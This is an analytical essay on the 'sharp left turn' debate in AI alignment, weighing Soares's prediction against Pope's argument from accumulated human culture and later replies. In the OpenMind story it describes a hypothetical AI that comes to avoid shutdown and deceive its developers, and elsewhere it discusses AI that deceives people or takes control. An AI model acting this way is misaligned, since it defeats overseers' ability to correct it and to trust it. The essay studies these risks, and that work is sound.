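# Whether the sharp left turn concern survives the argument from accumulated human culture

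## The sharp left turn and the argument that pretraining already used up human culture

The sharp left turn is a predicted moment in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) when a system's abilities begin to work far outside the situations it was trained on, while the good behaviour its developers trained into it breaks down. Nate Soares named the prediction in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. His main illustration was human evolution, in which one species of ape pulled far ahead of every other animal in a short time and stopped living by the standard that natural selection had applied to it.

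Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, answered in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human leap happened because culture began to accumulate, so each generation could start from what the last one knew. He sees nothing in AI development that could cause a second leap of that kind. Some readers of the exchange go further and think language models already got the benefit of human culture by training on human writing, and can't get it again.

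If abilities and good behaviour improve together and gradually, developers can study each new system and fix its problems before they build the next one. If Soares is right, though, good results on today's systems are falsely reassuring, because the trouble starts only after the turn.

### What training does, and what natural selection favours

Most leading AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with a numerical weight on every connection between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that a training algorithm adjusts these weights when the network makes mistakes. The standard algorithm is gradient descent. It expresses the network's error on some examples as one number, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that number, and changes every weight slightly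 to reduce the error. In symbols, each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the error, ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times. Programmers do not write the skills or goals that result.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast body of human writing. It cannot predict a chemistry textbook well without picking up some chemistry, so pretraining passes on much of what people have written down. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have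 come increasingly from work done after pretraining and from extra computation while the model is in use. Earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and from more data and computing power in the initial training.

A model generalizes when it keeps working in situations unlike those it saw in training. For example, a model that has practised only on three-digit sums has generalized if it gets ten-digit sums right. Goals can also fail to generalize, and this failure is harder to notice. Suppose training rewards a cleaning robot whenever its camera shows a spotless floor. The robot may end up disposed to clean, or disposed to keep dirt out of the camera's view, and both dispositions produce the same behavior in a bare training room. In a house with a rug, a robot with the second disposition could sweep dirt under the rug instead of removing it. Alignment is the degree to which a system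 pursues what its developers intend. A system's trained values are the goals and dispositions that training actually gave it, whether or not its developers intended them.

In biology, inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success at passing on its genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. An animal that gives up one offspring so that a full sister can raise three more increases its inclusive genetic fitness. Full sisters share on average half of their genes, so the sister's three offspring count as one and a half of the animal's own. Natural selection favours whatever raises inclusive genetic fitness, but animals pursue food, mates and safety, and for most of the history of life no animal could have formed the idea of fitness.

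### Soares's prediction

Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that could threaten the world more or less by itself. It would probably not need practice at its most impressive feats. Humans reached the Moon without a long period of selection for better rocket engineers, because brains that had evolved for other purposes were good enough at rocketry. To illustrate how abrupt such a change can be, Soares points out that humans with machines have far surpassed every other animal on measures such as airspeed, altitude and the weight of cargo they can carry.

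Soares also predicts that as the system's abilities leap, its alignment will turn out to have been shallow. He supports this with the example of inclusive genetic fitness. Natural selection shaped our ancestors only by that standard, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served fitness well enough at the time. Their descendants later became able to understand fitness and reason about how to maximize it, but they did not adopt it as a goal. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to make them give up good food and choose what to eat by calculating its effect on fitness.

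Soares also tells the story of an imaginary company, OpenMind. Its staff train AI systems in video games and simulations, and the work goes well. The systems pursue objectives that the staff describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, which the staff count as progress towards an AI that accepts being switched off. They refrain from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and they answer moral questions as well as they answer others. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. Its training against wishful thinking carries over, because avoiding wishful thinking is part of reasoning accurately. Its training to accept shutdown fails, and it begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive the staff where deception helps. Soares expects this difference because many kinds of training push a system towards the same accurate ways of thinking, and nothing pushes as hard towards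 the developers' goals.

Soares explains in a footnote that he has in mind intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. He does not mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself, using the abilities it gains each time to do so again. That is one way to take a sharp left turn, but humans outstripped the other animals with hardly any understanding of their own minds, let alone control over them. In another footnote, he lists in advance some evidence that would not reassure him, including language models that do as well on moral questions as on others. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might AI that passed certain thresholds of ability without a left turn, although he cannot say exactly which thresholds. He admits that this is inconvenient, because people who doubt the prediction now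 are likely to go on doubting it until it is too late.

Soares expected some readers to object that humans beat the rest of the ecosystem simply by inventing culture, and that nothing inside an existing culture could do the same to us. He chose not to argue the point. Pope's essay, published on 11 April 2023, is the fullest version of this objection. Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it won one of two first prizes of $50,000 from a field of 135 submissions to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The judges said they did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

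### Pope's argument from culture

Pope begins with an ordinary animal species. The animals in each generation learn throughout their lives, and their brains together take many billions of small learning steps. In Pope's account, nearly all of this learning is lost when they die, and the next generation inherits only a slight shift in which genes are common.

Through culture, people pass on a fraction of what they learn to the next generation, which can add to it. They do this by teaching, imitating and talking. Pope compares this to a machine learning technique in which a trained model supplies the training material for a new one. Learning within a lifetime is far faster than genetic change, so once some of that learning could be passed on, human abilities could grow at closer to the speed of learning.

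Pope roughly estimates the difference by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One brain then makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn ends up in the lasting stock of culture, that still leaves about 120,000 updates per generation, so Pope concludes that culture advances some 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

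The calculation treats a brain update and a generation of natural selection as equal amounts of learning, which nobody can check, though Pope thinks the brain's update is probably the better of the two. His conclusion holds even if the numbers are far off. If only one part in a million of what people learn lasted, culture would still run about 1,200 times faster than genes, and the advantage would vanish only when the surviving share fell to around one part in a billion. A more serious doubt is whether counting updates measures anything like ability. Most of what people learn is either private (where the keys are) or a repeat of what their parents learned (how to walk), so it adds nothing to shared knowledge. Pope's figure of one part in 10,000 has to account for all of this, and he offers it as an assumption. The arithmetic is sound as an argument that culture can move much faster than genes,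 but it doesn't show how sudden the change was.

If Pope is right, human brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, and the improvement mattered little until what they learned could accumulate. The human record would then give no reason to think that a slightly better learner will suddenly become a vastly more able one. Pope also argues that AI developers have never run a process as wasteful as evolution. They put most of their computation into a single long training run for one large model, rather than starting millions of small learners from scratch, letting each one learn a great deal, deleting them all and then making one small change to the design. In that sense, Pope writes, AI developers have "already figured out and applied" the sharp left turn.

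Pope anticipates the objection that developers also train each new model from scratch, so the computation that went into earlier models seems to be wasted in the same way. He answers that each leading model uses a multiple of the computation of the one before. He gives no figures, but if every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on of the newest one's computation, or about 11%. If every model used only twice as much, the earlier ones together would have used no more than the newest. Perfect reuse of every past training run would then at most double the computation available to the developer, which is far less than a factor of 100,000.

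Pope also considers the computation that developers use to choose a model's design before the main training run. This is the nearest thing in AI to evolution's outer loop. OpenAI reported that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computation, because extensive tuning at full size was not feasible. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computation as the final run. He also mentions a training method with one learner inside another, which gave the inner learner 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer process. Researchers later removed almost all of that inner computation and got about the same performance.

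Pope says that an AI project would repeat the human event for the same reasons only if its developers did three things. They would have to create a learner inside their training process whose own objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the process around it, and let it run without supervision or interference. Optimization power is roughly how much effective searching and improving a process does. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a later attempt to compare Soares's and Pope's views, calls the room a learner has before the outer process corrects it "slack". Evolution left brains a huge amount of slack because it could correct them only through who had descendants. Pope thinks no sane developer would copy this arrangement, even one who cared only about ability.

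Pope uses a story about cars to show how little he thinks evolution can teach us. Some engineers want to build cars that carry heavy loads, and somebody warns them that powerful cars tend to explode. None of their prototypes has exploded, and the only evidence for the warning is that some cars from an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., did. The engineers discover that EVO-Inc. is run by insane space clowns who used live landmines as hubcaps. Knowing this, they need not worry that cars have a general tendency to explode, and would be foolish to add armour against shrapnel. Fuel tanks can still catch fire in a crash, but EVO-Inc.'s record doesn't help with that problem. In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope explained that he wanted an example of two situations that look alike but have entirely different causes.

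The story is persuasive because everybody can see the landmines, and Pope's formal argument likewise depends on knowing the cause. *If* we understand the mechanism behind humanity's leap, and *if* that mechanism does not apply to AI development, then we have no reason to use evolution in forecasts about AI, even as an illustration. Jan Kulveit replied in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023) that the first condition fails. Many animals pass on what they have learned by means other than genes. Their young imitate them, hormones in the womb carry signals about the outside world, and a beaver inherits a dam. Kulveit notes that about a tenth of the neurons in parts of the monkey brain respond both when the animal acts and when it watches another animal perform the same action, which seems very useful for copying a parent. If passing learning across generations would greatly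 benefit any species that could do it, it is odd that so many species had the means and only humans gained that benefit.

Pope had already answered this objection in the comments under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, arguing that the channels other animals use are already at capacity. If genetic information grows by g units per generation, a species with genes alone has gt units after t generations. A species whose young can also absorb a fixed amount c from their parents has gt + c, so it stays ahead by a constant but grows no faster. A species whose stock of culture itself grows by k units per generation has gt + kt, and if k is 100,000 times g, the genetic term hardly matters. This explains why what beavers pass on to their young never grew into a civilization, but not what removed the limit for humans.

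Kulveit focuses on that gap. The ceiling may have risen gradually as brains and teaching improved, or something specific may have removed it, with symbolic language the usual candidate. He imagines a world in which an ancestor who repeats the right 128-bit string gains a magical survival advantage. The ancestor may have had plenty of capacity for copying all along and lacked only the string. The jump in that world is sudden and has little to do with how much one generation can pass to the next. Kulveit does not claim that this happened. He argues that ten thousand generations of genes adapting to culture have hidden the evidence, and that ignorance about the human case cannot justify confidence about AI. That seems right, but if nobody knows why humans leapt, the leap does not give Soares much support either. Kulveit says he shares Pope's doubts about several of the strong conclusions people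 draw from human evolution.

### The two routes that Pope leaves open

Pope does not deny that AI could improve very fast. He distinguishes "fast takeoff", a rapid climb to abilities far beyond human ones, from the sharp left turn. When a commenter's summary of the essay used the two terms interchangeably, Pope replied that "sharp left turn" also suggests that capabilities generalize further than alignment does.

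He sees two ways a fast takeoff might happen. First, AI systems might contribute to AI research, and the better systems that resulted would contribute more. He would expect progress to speed up sharply around the time AI systems began contributing more than humans. Second, AI systems might seek out new training data for themselves. A system trying to improve at bioengineering, for example, could run its own cycle of experiment and analysis far faster than human laboratories do.

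Pope argues that neither route would match what culture did for humans, because neither suddenly releases a learner many thousands of times faster than whatever came before. Researchers can also experiment on both with present systems. He expects the gains to be less general than Soares fears. Humans became capable in so many fields because they spent centuries widening their own training data through science, and he thinks an AI would likewise have to gather new data from a field before it became much better there. He also expects present alignment techniques to keep working through both kinds of gains, though he considers systems that keep revising their own training data riskier.

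By late 2026, AI was already speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, that the developer Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If the contributions simply add, the speed-up makes up half of the doubled rate, and AI supplies 80% of that half, or about 40% of the total. That is slightly below the crossing point at which Pope expects the bend. His essay therefore allows for fast progress, but denies that the human precedent is any evidence about it or about what would happen to trained values along the way.

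### The one-time-harvest argument

Others have used Pope's reasoning to make a broader argument, which is the one people raise most often in response to the sharp left turn. It can be called the one-time-harvest argument, though Pope does not use that phrase. The argument goes as follows.

1. The human leap came from culture beginning to accumulate.
2. Pretraining hands that accumulation to AI.
3. The gain can be taken only once.
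4. No reserve of similar size remains.
5. So there is no reason to expect a sudden and general leap in AI capabilities, nor the failure of trained values that Soares says would come with it.

Premise 1 is Pope's, and much of the evidence favours some form of it. A commenter on his essay cited *The Secret of Our Success*, a book on cultural evolution by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. By the commenter's account, young children do no better than young chimpanzees on a wide range of mental tests, except those they can solve by copying somebody, where they do far better. That fits a species whose advantage lies in learning from others, but it is weaker evidence about how the advantage began, because the children descend from thousands of generations that culture had already shaped. Kulveit raises this difficulty about every comparison of living humans with living apes. Nobody in the exchange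 doubts that culture mattered enormously, but the premise is doubtful if it means that a wider channel between generations was the whole change.

Premise 2 departs from Pope's essay, which says that AI developers have already avoided evolution's waste by using their computation on one long course of learning. That would be true even of a system that had never read any human writing. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, comes close to the premise's separate claim about text when he restates Pope's case. In his restatement, humans transmit ideas at high bandwidth, all other animals do so at much lower bandwidth, and language models belong with the humans. On this reading, a language model resembles a person who grew up in a culture, while an ape must work everything out alone. This description of pretraining is plainly right up to a point, since a new model does not need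 thousands of years to rediscover arithmetic and metallurgy.

But the two readings concern different sources of possible gains. One is the learning that a process produces and then discards, and the other is the knowledge that a civilization has stored. A developer might have used up either source without drawing on the other, so evidence that AI training wastes little computation does not show that models have learned all they can from human text.

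That makes premise 3 less simple than it looks. Two students can read the same books and learn very different amounts, so the benefit of culture doesn't come only from having access to it. If it did, the premise would be close to a truism, because access can be gained only once. The gain comes once only if a model gets all of it from the first reading, or if better learners who return to the same books find little more in them.

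The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and the strength of that premise depends on the words "of similar size". Pope's standard is evolution's waste, which he describes as a hidden factor of around a billion in resources, or the 100,000-fold difference in speed that he derives from it. AI plausibly has no reserve that large, but Soares's prediction requires only enough of a gain for a system to master a few dangerous sciences, and no one has worked out how big that gain would have to be. On Pope's figures, a reserve a thousand times smaller than humanity's would still speed up an AI a hundredfold.

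The conclusion, premise 5, also goes further than premises 1 to 4 support. Together, those premises would show that one known route to a sudden leap has closed. They would leave no reason to expect a leap only if the human case were the only reason anyone had. Pope sees this gap and asks why, without the analogy, we should give special attention to the very specific idea that AIs will suddenly become more general at the same moment as all our alignment techniques fail. That is a fair question to put to Soares, since anyone who predicts two events at once should give a reason for each and a reason why they would coincide, but asking it does not show that no such reasons exist.

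### Whether progress slows at the edge of human culture

A related claim on the same forums is that AI will catch up with human culture quickly and then slow down. The argument is that ideas and methods last when people can learn them, pass them on and combine them with others, so the surviving ones suit human learners. If AI learns in a broadly similar way, they will suit AI too. A model would then quickly reach the limit of human knowledge and make the easy discoveries just past it. After that it would slow down, because it would have to find new ideas without a supply of tested ones to copy. People might then find it unexpectedly easy to keep up.

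This goes further than the one-time-harvest argument. Premise 4 rules out another jump but is compatible with decades of progress at the same steady rate. To predict a slowdown, one must also assume that ready-made culture produced most of the progress, and that more computation, better training methods and feedback from the world could not replace it.

So far the measurements show no slowdown. METR rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks at the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about twelve hours. That was faster growth than from 2019 to 2025, when horizons doubled a little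 less than twice a year, but the twelve-hour estimate is very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR has few very long tasks to test with. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and were becoming harder to measure.

These results are weaker evidence against the slowdown than they may seem. Experts already know how to do a programming task that takes them twelve hours, so a model can progress from five-hour tasks to twelve-hour ones using only knowledge that human culture already contains. METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic is more relevant to the claim, because AI research is largely about discovering things that no existing text contains. If AI is speeding up that research, it is still useful beyond the limit of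 what people have written down.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) urges caution about all such curves. Naam compared forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Real research is messier than a test, so people who treat the benchmark curves as a measure of it will expect too much too soon. But OpenAI's horizon did grow over those months, which means that progress there was slower than forecast but had not levelled off.

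## Whether the concern ever rested on human evolution

Some defenders of the sharp left turn concern think Pope's argument from culture doesn't address their position at all. In their view, nobody bases the prediction on human evolution, which only illustrates it, so a better account of human evolution doesn't weaken the prediction. Readers can check this claim about what people argued and why against what Soares and others wrote between 2022 and 2025.

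Whether the sharp left turn concern ever rested on human evolution depends on the role the example plays. It could be the origin of the concern, evidence for it, or an illustration of it. August Kekulé, a nineteenth-century chemist, said he worked out the ring shape of benzene after a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was the origin of his belief but not evidence for it, because a chemist is no more likely to dream of snakes if benzene is a ring than if it isn't. The evidence came from experiments on the compounds that benzene forms. Teachers now use the snake as an illustration, which helps students remember the ring but doesn't make it any more probable.

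Human evolution could also serve either the claim that capabilities leap or the claim that values diverge from whatever the training process selected for. Each could be true without the other. Squirrels don't pursue inclusive genetic fitness as a goal any more than people do, yet their capabilities never leapt. A species could also make a leap in capabilities and still care only about its descendants.

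### Soares's post of 2022

The original post gives the defenders a good deal of support. Soares explains in a footnote that he means intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", not recursive self-improvement. He therefore defines the turn by an ability and leaves its cause open. The definition would fit an AI that gained this ability through culture, a bigger network or a training method nobody has thought of yet.

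His refusal to argue with the culture objection also helps the defenders. He lists it with two other replies he often hears, that natural selection did not optimize very intelligently and that humans may not have been far above the evolutionary trend. His only answer to all three is that people who don't believe in the hard problem are sure not to tackle it. If his whole case had rested on the human leap, he would have had a strong motive to defend it there. But he also says that he is summarizing his position instead of arguing for it, so he may have left out a defense only to keep the post short.

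Better support comes from the passage where Soares explains why he expects alignment to fail while capabilities carry over. His reason, that training pushes harder towards accurate thinking than towards the developers' goals, is about reasoning itself. He mentions natural selection only in a parenthesis, as something this reason would explain, since selection produced general intelligence without understanding or foresight. He is using the theory to explain the human case, not inferring the theory from it. He also concedes that AI developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can anticipate the difficulty and adjust their training.

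But the same post contains passages that are hard to read this way. Soares calls the failure of humans to pursue inclusive genetic fitness his "central analogy", which doesn't settle much, since a central analogy may still only illustrate. The other well-known phrase, "the one real example", is harder to explain away. It appears in his reply to people who say that before a small team builds an AI able to kill everyone, a larger actor such as a state will have a slightly weaker one, and that this will stop any single AI from taking control of the future. They are assuming that abilities grow gradually. Soares answers only that in the one real example we have of intelligence being developed, natural selection found *Homo sapiens*, whose abilities rose sharply above those of other animals. An illustration can't rebut someone who doubts that an event is likely, so he must be using the human leap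 as evidence that capabilities leap.

In another footnote, Soares writes that "we've already seen" most of the evidence he expects to give advance warning of the problem. He doesn't list this evidence, but human evolution is the only past case of a sharp left turn that he describes.

Soares's examples about values are more mixed. He says that chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this is no reason to expect an enhanced chimp to be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger once it understood fitness. Nobody has enhanced a chimp, so this can only illustrate his point. He also says that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction. This is an observation of real people, so it could count as evidence that better reasoning doesn't change goals.

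A commenter on the post asked whether raising a child also counts as a real example of intelligence developing. If it does, Soares has billions of examples instead of one, and in nearly all of them ability grows over about twenty years without a sudden break. A defender could reply that a child starts with a brain that evolution has already made general, so childhood can't show how generality first arises. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that becoming general is a distinct event worth asking about, which is part of what Soares set out to show.

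The plainest statement of the defenders' view comes from Ronny Fernandez, whose tweets a reader copied into the comments under Soares's post. Fernandez dislikes comparisons with human evolution "except as illustrations". He doesn't think they convinced the people who use them, and says they didn't convince him. He believes people can reach the same conclusions from what they know about agency, and he sketches an argument about how briefly one can describe good reasoning compared with human values. Fernandez can reliably say how he came to his own view, but he is guessing about everyone else. Even if he is right, people can come to a belief for one reason and later defend it in public with another, which critics are entitled to test.

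### The reply that the argument concerns a level of ability

A commenter under Pope's essay made a similar defence in more detail, noting that Soares's post never mentions gradient descent and that AI systems will probably gain many abilities in other ways long before any sharp left turn. One example was Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that runs a language model in a loop to work through a task in many steps. Volunteers were improving its public code without retraining the model, and a later version might be able to make such improvements itself.

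Pope answered that this was the kind of case he had in mind. His essay is about bursts of ability that come from something other than gradient descent, and much of its second half deals with improvement from such sources. He added that the human example gives no reason to expect such a burst from Auto-GPT, because the human leap depended on suddenly releasing about a billion times more optimization power than had been usable before.

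The commenter was not satisfied. On this reading of Soares, the argument is about a range of ability that begins at about human level, not about how a system gets there or how much optimization comes before or after. Behaviour should change in that range because a human-level AI can, by definition, reflect on itself, deceive people and have insights that no person has had. Refuting Pope's version of the sharp left turn would therefore not refute Soares's version.

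This is largely right as a reading of Soares, and it fits his footnote about dangerous generality. It also shows that Pope can't refute the whole concern by explaining one historical leap. But calling something a "regime" leaves open how quickly a system enters it. If a human-level AI can deceive by definition, then some AI on the way to human level can deceive a little, and developers might encounter the problem in milder forms first. To argue for a *sharp* turn, the defender needs a reason to think that the abilities arrive close together, or that a small increase past some threshold makes an enormous difference. The familiar reason is that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and very different powers. So a defender who gives this reply is likely to appeal to human evolution again when asked why a system would enter the regime suddenly.

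### The book of 2025

Soares kept using the example of evolution after critics began to attack it, which suggests that it was more than a teaching aid. In 2025, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers arguing that superhuman AI would kill everybody. Natural selection is the leading example in its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". The economist Robin Hanson paraphrased the book's core argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. By his account, it begins with the claim that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind is little help in predicting what the mind will want in other circumstances. Someone who knew only what selection rewarded could not easily have foreseen ice cream, artificial sweeteners or contraception, and the book argues that what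 an AI will want is similarly hard to predict from its training.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the book's website, retells the story of hunger and fitness at greater length and contrasts people's jumble of urges with the "single, unified objective" that shaped their ancestors.

In the 2022 post, the human example supported both the leap and the divergence of values, but in the book's fourth chapter it supports only the divergence, which is the first step of a longer argument. Yudkowsky and Soares go on to claim that developers will find some of the resulting oddities hard to spot and fix, and that some will appear only after an AI has reflected at length or built other AIs. They accept that the situation would be different if every complication appeared early and were easy to fix. Human evolution can support the first step, that a training objective doesn't settle what the trained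 mind wants, but it can hardly support the claims about what developers will manage to spot and fix, because nobody was inspecting early humans and correcting them.

Yudkowsky and Soares are also more careful with the comparison than their critics sometimes allow. On another page of the site, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they warn against generic biological analogies and contrast selection with gradient descent. Everything selection encoded about building a human had to fit in about three billion DNA bases. At two bits per base, that is roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Selection could add only a handful of bits in each generation. By their account, gradient descent extracts much more information from a thousand batches of text than selection writes into genes over a thousand generations.

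They think this difference makes matters worse. When ancestral humans gained by looking like good friends, the genome had no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, so selection produced people who really were friendly, which took less information to encode. Gradient descent can instill a vast number of conversational patterns, so that shortcut is less necessary. Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same difference. Selection could shape the mind only indirectly, through genes, whereas gradient descent acts on the network itself, so developers who choose what to reward should have more control over what they get.

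Both inferences are plausible, but they come from knowing how gradient descent works, and the human example serves mainly as a contrast. The warning also limits how Yudkowsky and Soares can use evolution elsewhere. They say that a second run of evolution from the jellyfish stage would almost certainly produce different results. That supports the claim that nobody can predict the values of a trained mind, but it makes it harder to defend using one run as a guide to how suddenly minds become powerful.

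Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who say critics accuse their own work of endangering the world, object that the book argues from vague theory and "lengthy parables and analogies" instead of evidence. This is a fair description of the book's style, but it doesn't show that the argument can do without the human example. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, one speaker grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ but denies that the differences affect the lessons he draws from evolution. He is relying on the example, because he draws his lessons from it rather than only using it to illustrate them.

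So the defenders' historical claim is partly right. Soares had a theory that did not depend on human evolution, and Fernandez is believable when he says that something else persuaded him. But since 2022 the leading advocates have also offered human evolution as evidence, first for both claims and later chiefly for the divergence of values, so critics who responded to it were answering an argument that advocates had made.

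### What the argument from culture reaches

The argument from culture bears directly on only one of the six combinations of role and claim, the use of evolution as evidence that capabilities leap. If human capabilities leapt because a barrier to passing learning between generations was removed, and AI training has no such barrier to remove, then the human leap is weak evidence that AI capabilities will leap.

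Pope goes further and says that nobody should use evolution in forecasts of AI progress, even to illustrate a mechanism that might produce a leap. The snake example suggests that he is right about mechanisms. Benzene and snakes share no causes, and the picture does no harm because students take only the shape from it. But an illustration of a mechanism tells people how something would come about. If a writer uses early humans to show how an AI might suddenly outgrow its training, and the mechanism was peculiar to early humans, readers will misunderstand how the change would happen and will probably feel more confident than they should. "An AI might change as much as humans did" is still a legitimate way to convey the size of the change.

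Given the argument from culture, someone who came to expect a leap in AI capabilities because of human evolution should ask whether they have any other reason to expect one, and they might find that they don't. The argument doesn't show that their belief is false, because people often reach true beliefs by bad inferences.

The argument from culture doesn't affect the claim about values in any of the three roles, because it explains how humans came to build rockets, not why they use condoms. Pope recognizes this and makes a separate argument about values that doesn't mention culture. Human brains, Pope argues, keep learning throughout life from reward and from errors in predicting what the senses will report. An ancient forager and a person who grows up near an ice-cream shop are therefore separate training runs of nearly the same design on different data, and it is unsurprising that they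 turn out differently. Pope rejects the usual description of human evolution, in which selection trained a creature in one environment and the creature then behaved differently in another. On this view, the human case provides no evidence about how far a *single* trained system will depart from its training when its circumstances change.

Mowshowitz replied that it is hardly comforting if the outcome depends on the new learner's data and training, because developers who keep training more capable systems on new data by new methods should then expect new outcomes each time. Pope found the reply baffling, because he could not see where else a system's values would come from. Developers choose the data and the rewards, which natural selection could not do for each child. In effect, the two agree that values depend on training but disagree about whether developers will choose well enough, and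 the example of humans using condoms despite being selected for fitness can't settle that.

Some people dispute whether human evolution supports the concern at all. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts humans as a triumph by evolution's own standard. There are about eight billion people and perhaps 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, a ratio of at least 25,000 to one, even though forms of the condom have existed for at least 5,000 years. Soares would answer that he is talking about what people aim at, and people don't aim at fitness. Both claims are right, because results and aims are different measures. A defender of the concern can add that birth rates in rich countries have fallen below replacement, so people's aims may yet reduce their reproductive success. But human numbers rose for nearly all of the period in which human abilities leapt, so the human case is not evidence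 that success by the original standard collapses *at the same moment* as abilities leap.

Another commenter under Soares's post pointed out that biologists usually measure fitness by how well one genetic variant does against others in the same species, and that what counts as fit changes with the environment. Natural selection therefore lacks the fixed measure of success that a developer has when training a network to recognize handwritten digits, which makes it harder to say exactly what humans failed to be aligned with.

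### How much the human leap should change anyone's mind

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the disagreement over the leap more exact. Let G be the hypothesis that general causes, present in any strong enough process of optimization, produce sharp left turns. Write P(leap | G) for the probability of a human leap if G is true. Then

P(G | leap) = P(leap | G) × P(G) ÷ [P(leap | G) × P(G) + P(leap | not G) × P(not G)].

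Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives G a probability of 0.30 before considering human history, and gives a human leap a probability of 0.95 if G is true. The updated probability of G then depends on how likely the leap would have been without general causes. If that probability is 0.05, the numerator is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, the denominator is 0.285 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.320, and the probability of G rises to 0.89. Other values give very different results.

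| P(leap \| not G) | How many times likelier the leap is under G | P(G) after counting the leap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.30 |

Pope belongs in the last row, and he describes the dispute in these terms in his reply to Mowshowitz. He reads Soares as saying that the human leap was almost certain if there are general causes and almost impossible if there aren't. Pope thinks it was almost certain either way, because evolution had been discarding nearly everything that brains learned, and a leap was bound to follow once that stopped. If he is right, the leap isn't evidence for or against general causes.

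The calculation also shows that the human leap, which everybody agrees happened, can't settle the matter by itself. Pope has to show that the leap was to be expected even if AI training has no general tendency for optimizing processes to produce faster ones. Showing that culture was important isn't enough, because culture might itself be an instance of such a tendency.

Kulveit doubts that anyone understands what happened with culture well enough to be so confident, and this doubt affects the probability of G. Suppose that, if G is false, there is an even chance that Pope's account is correct and the leap was almost certain (0.95), and an even chance that his account is wrong and the leap was a fluke (0.05). The probability of the leap without general causes is then 0.50, and G rises to 0.45. With 90% confidence in Pope's account, that probability is 0.86 and G rises only to 0.32. So Pope's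 conclusion can be nearly right without certainty about his account, but it requires much more than 50% confidence. Given how little anyone knows about the origin of language, a probability between 0.50 and 0.86 for a leap without general causes seems more reasonable than either 0.95 or 0.05. The human record would then be weak evidence for G.

### Mowshowitz's test and Pope's answer

Mowshowitz thought even this was too generous to Pope, whose title claims that evolution provides *no* evidence. He asked readers to imagine a different history, in which civilization took millions of years to reach its present state through slow, steady gains, and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. That history would have made a sharp left turn in AI seem less likely, he argued, so our actual history must make it seem more likely.

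The logic is sound, because today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold afterwards. If an observation would reassure someone, its absence must worry them somewhat. In the middle row of the table, a slow human rise would have cut G from 0.30 to 0.04, and the leap raises it to 0.45.

But the test shows only the direction of the change, and the size can be tiny. Suppose a human leap had a probability of 0.999 if G is true and 0.99 if it is false. A slow rise would then be ten times more likely without general causes than with them, and seeing one would cut the probability of G from 0.30 to 0.04, just as before. Seeing the leap would raise it only from 0.30 to 0.302. So someone could fully agree that Mowshowitz's slow-rising humans would be very reassuring and still learn almost nothing from real humans.

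Pope's own answer was close to this. He called the imagined history practically impossible and said it would break nearly all his models of how optimizing processes gain abilities. His new estimate would depend on the models that replaced them, which he could not predict. One would expect this answer, though it sounds evasive, from someone who considers the leap almost inevitable on every hypothesis.

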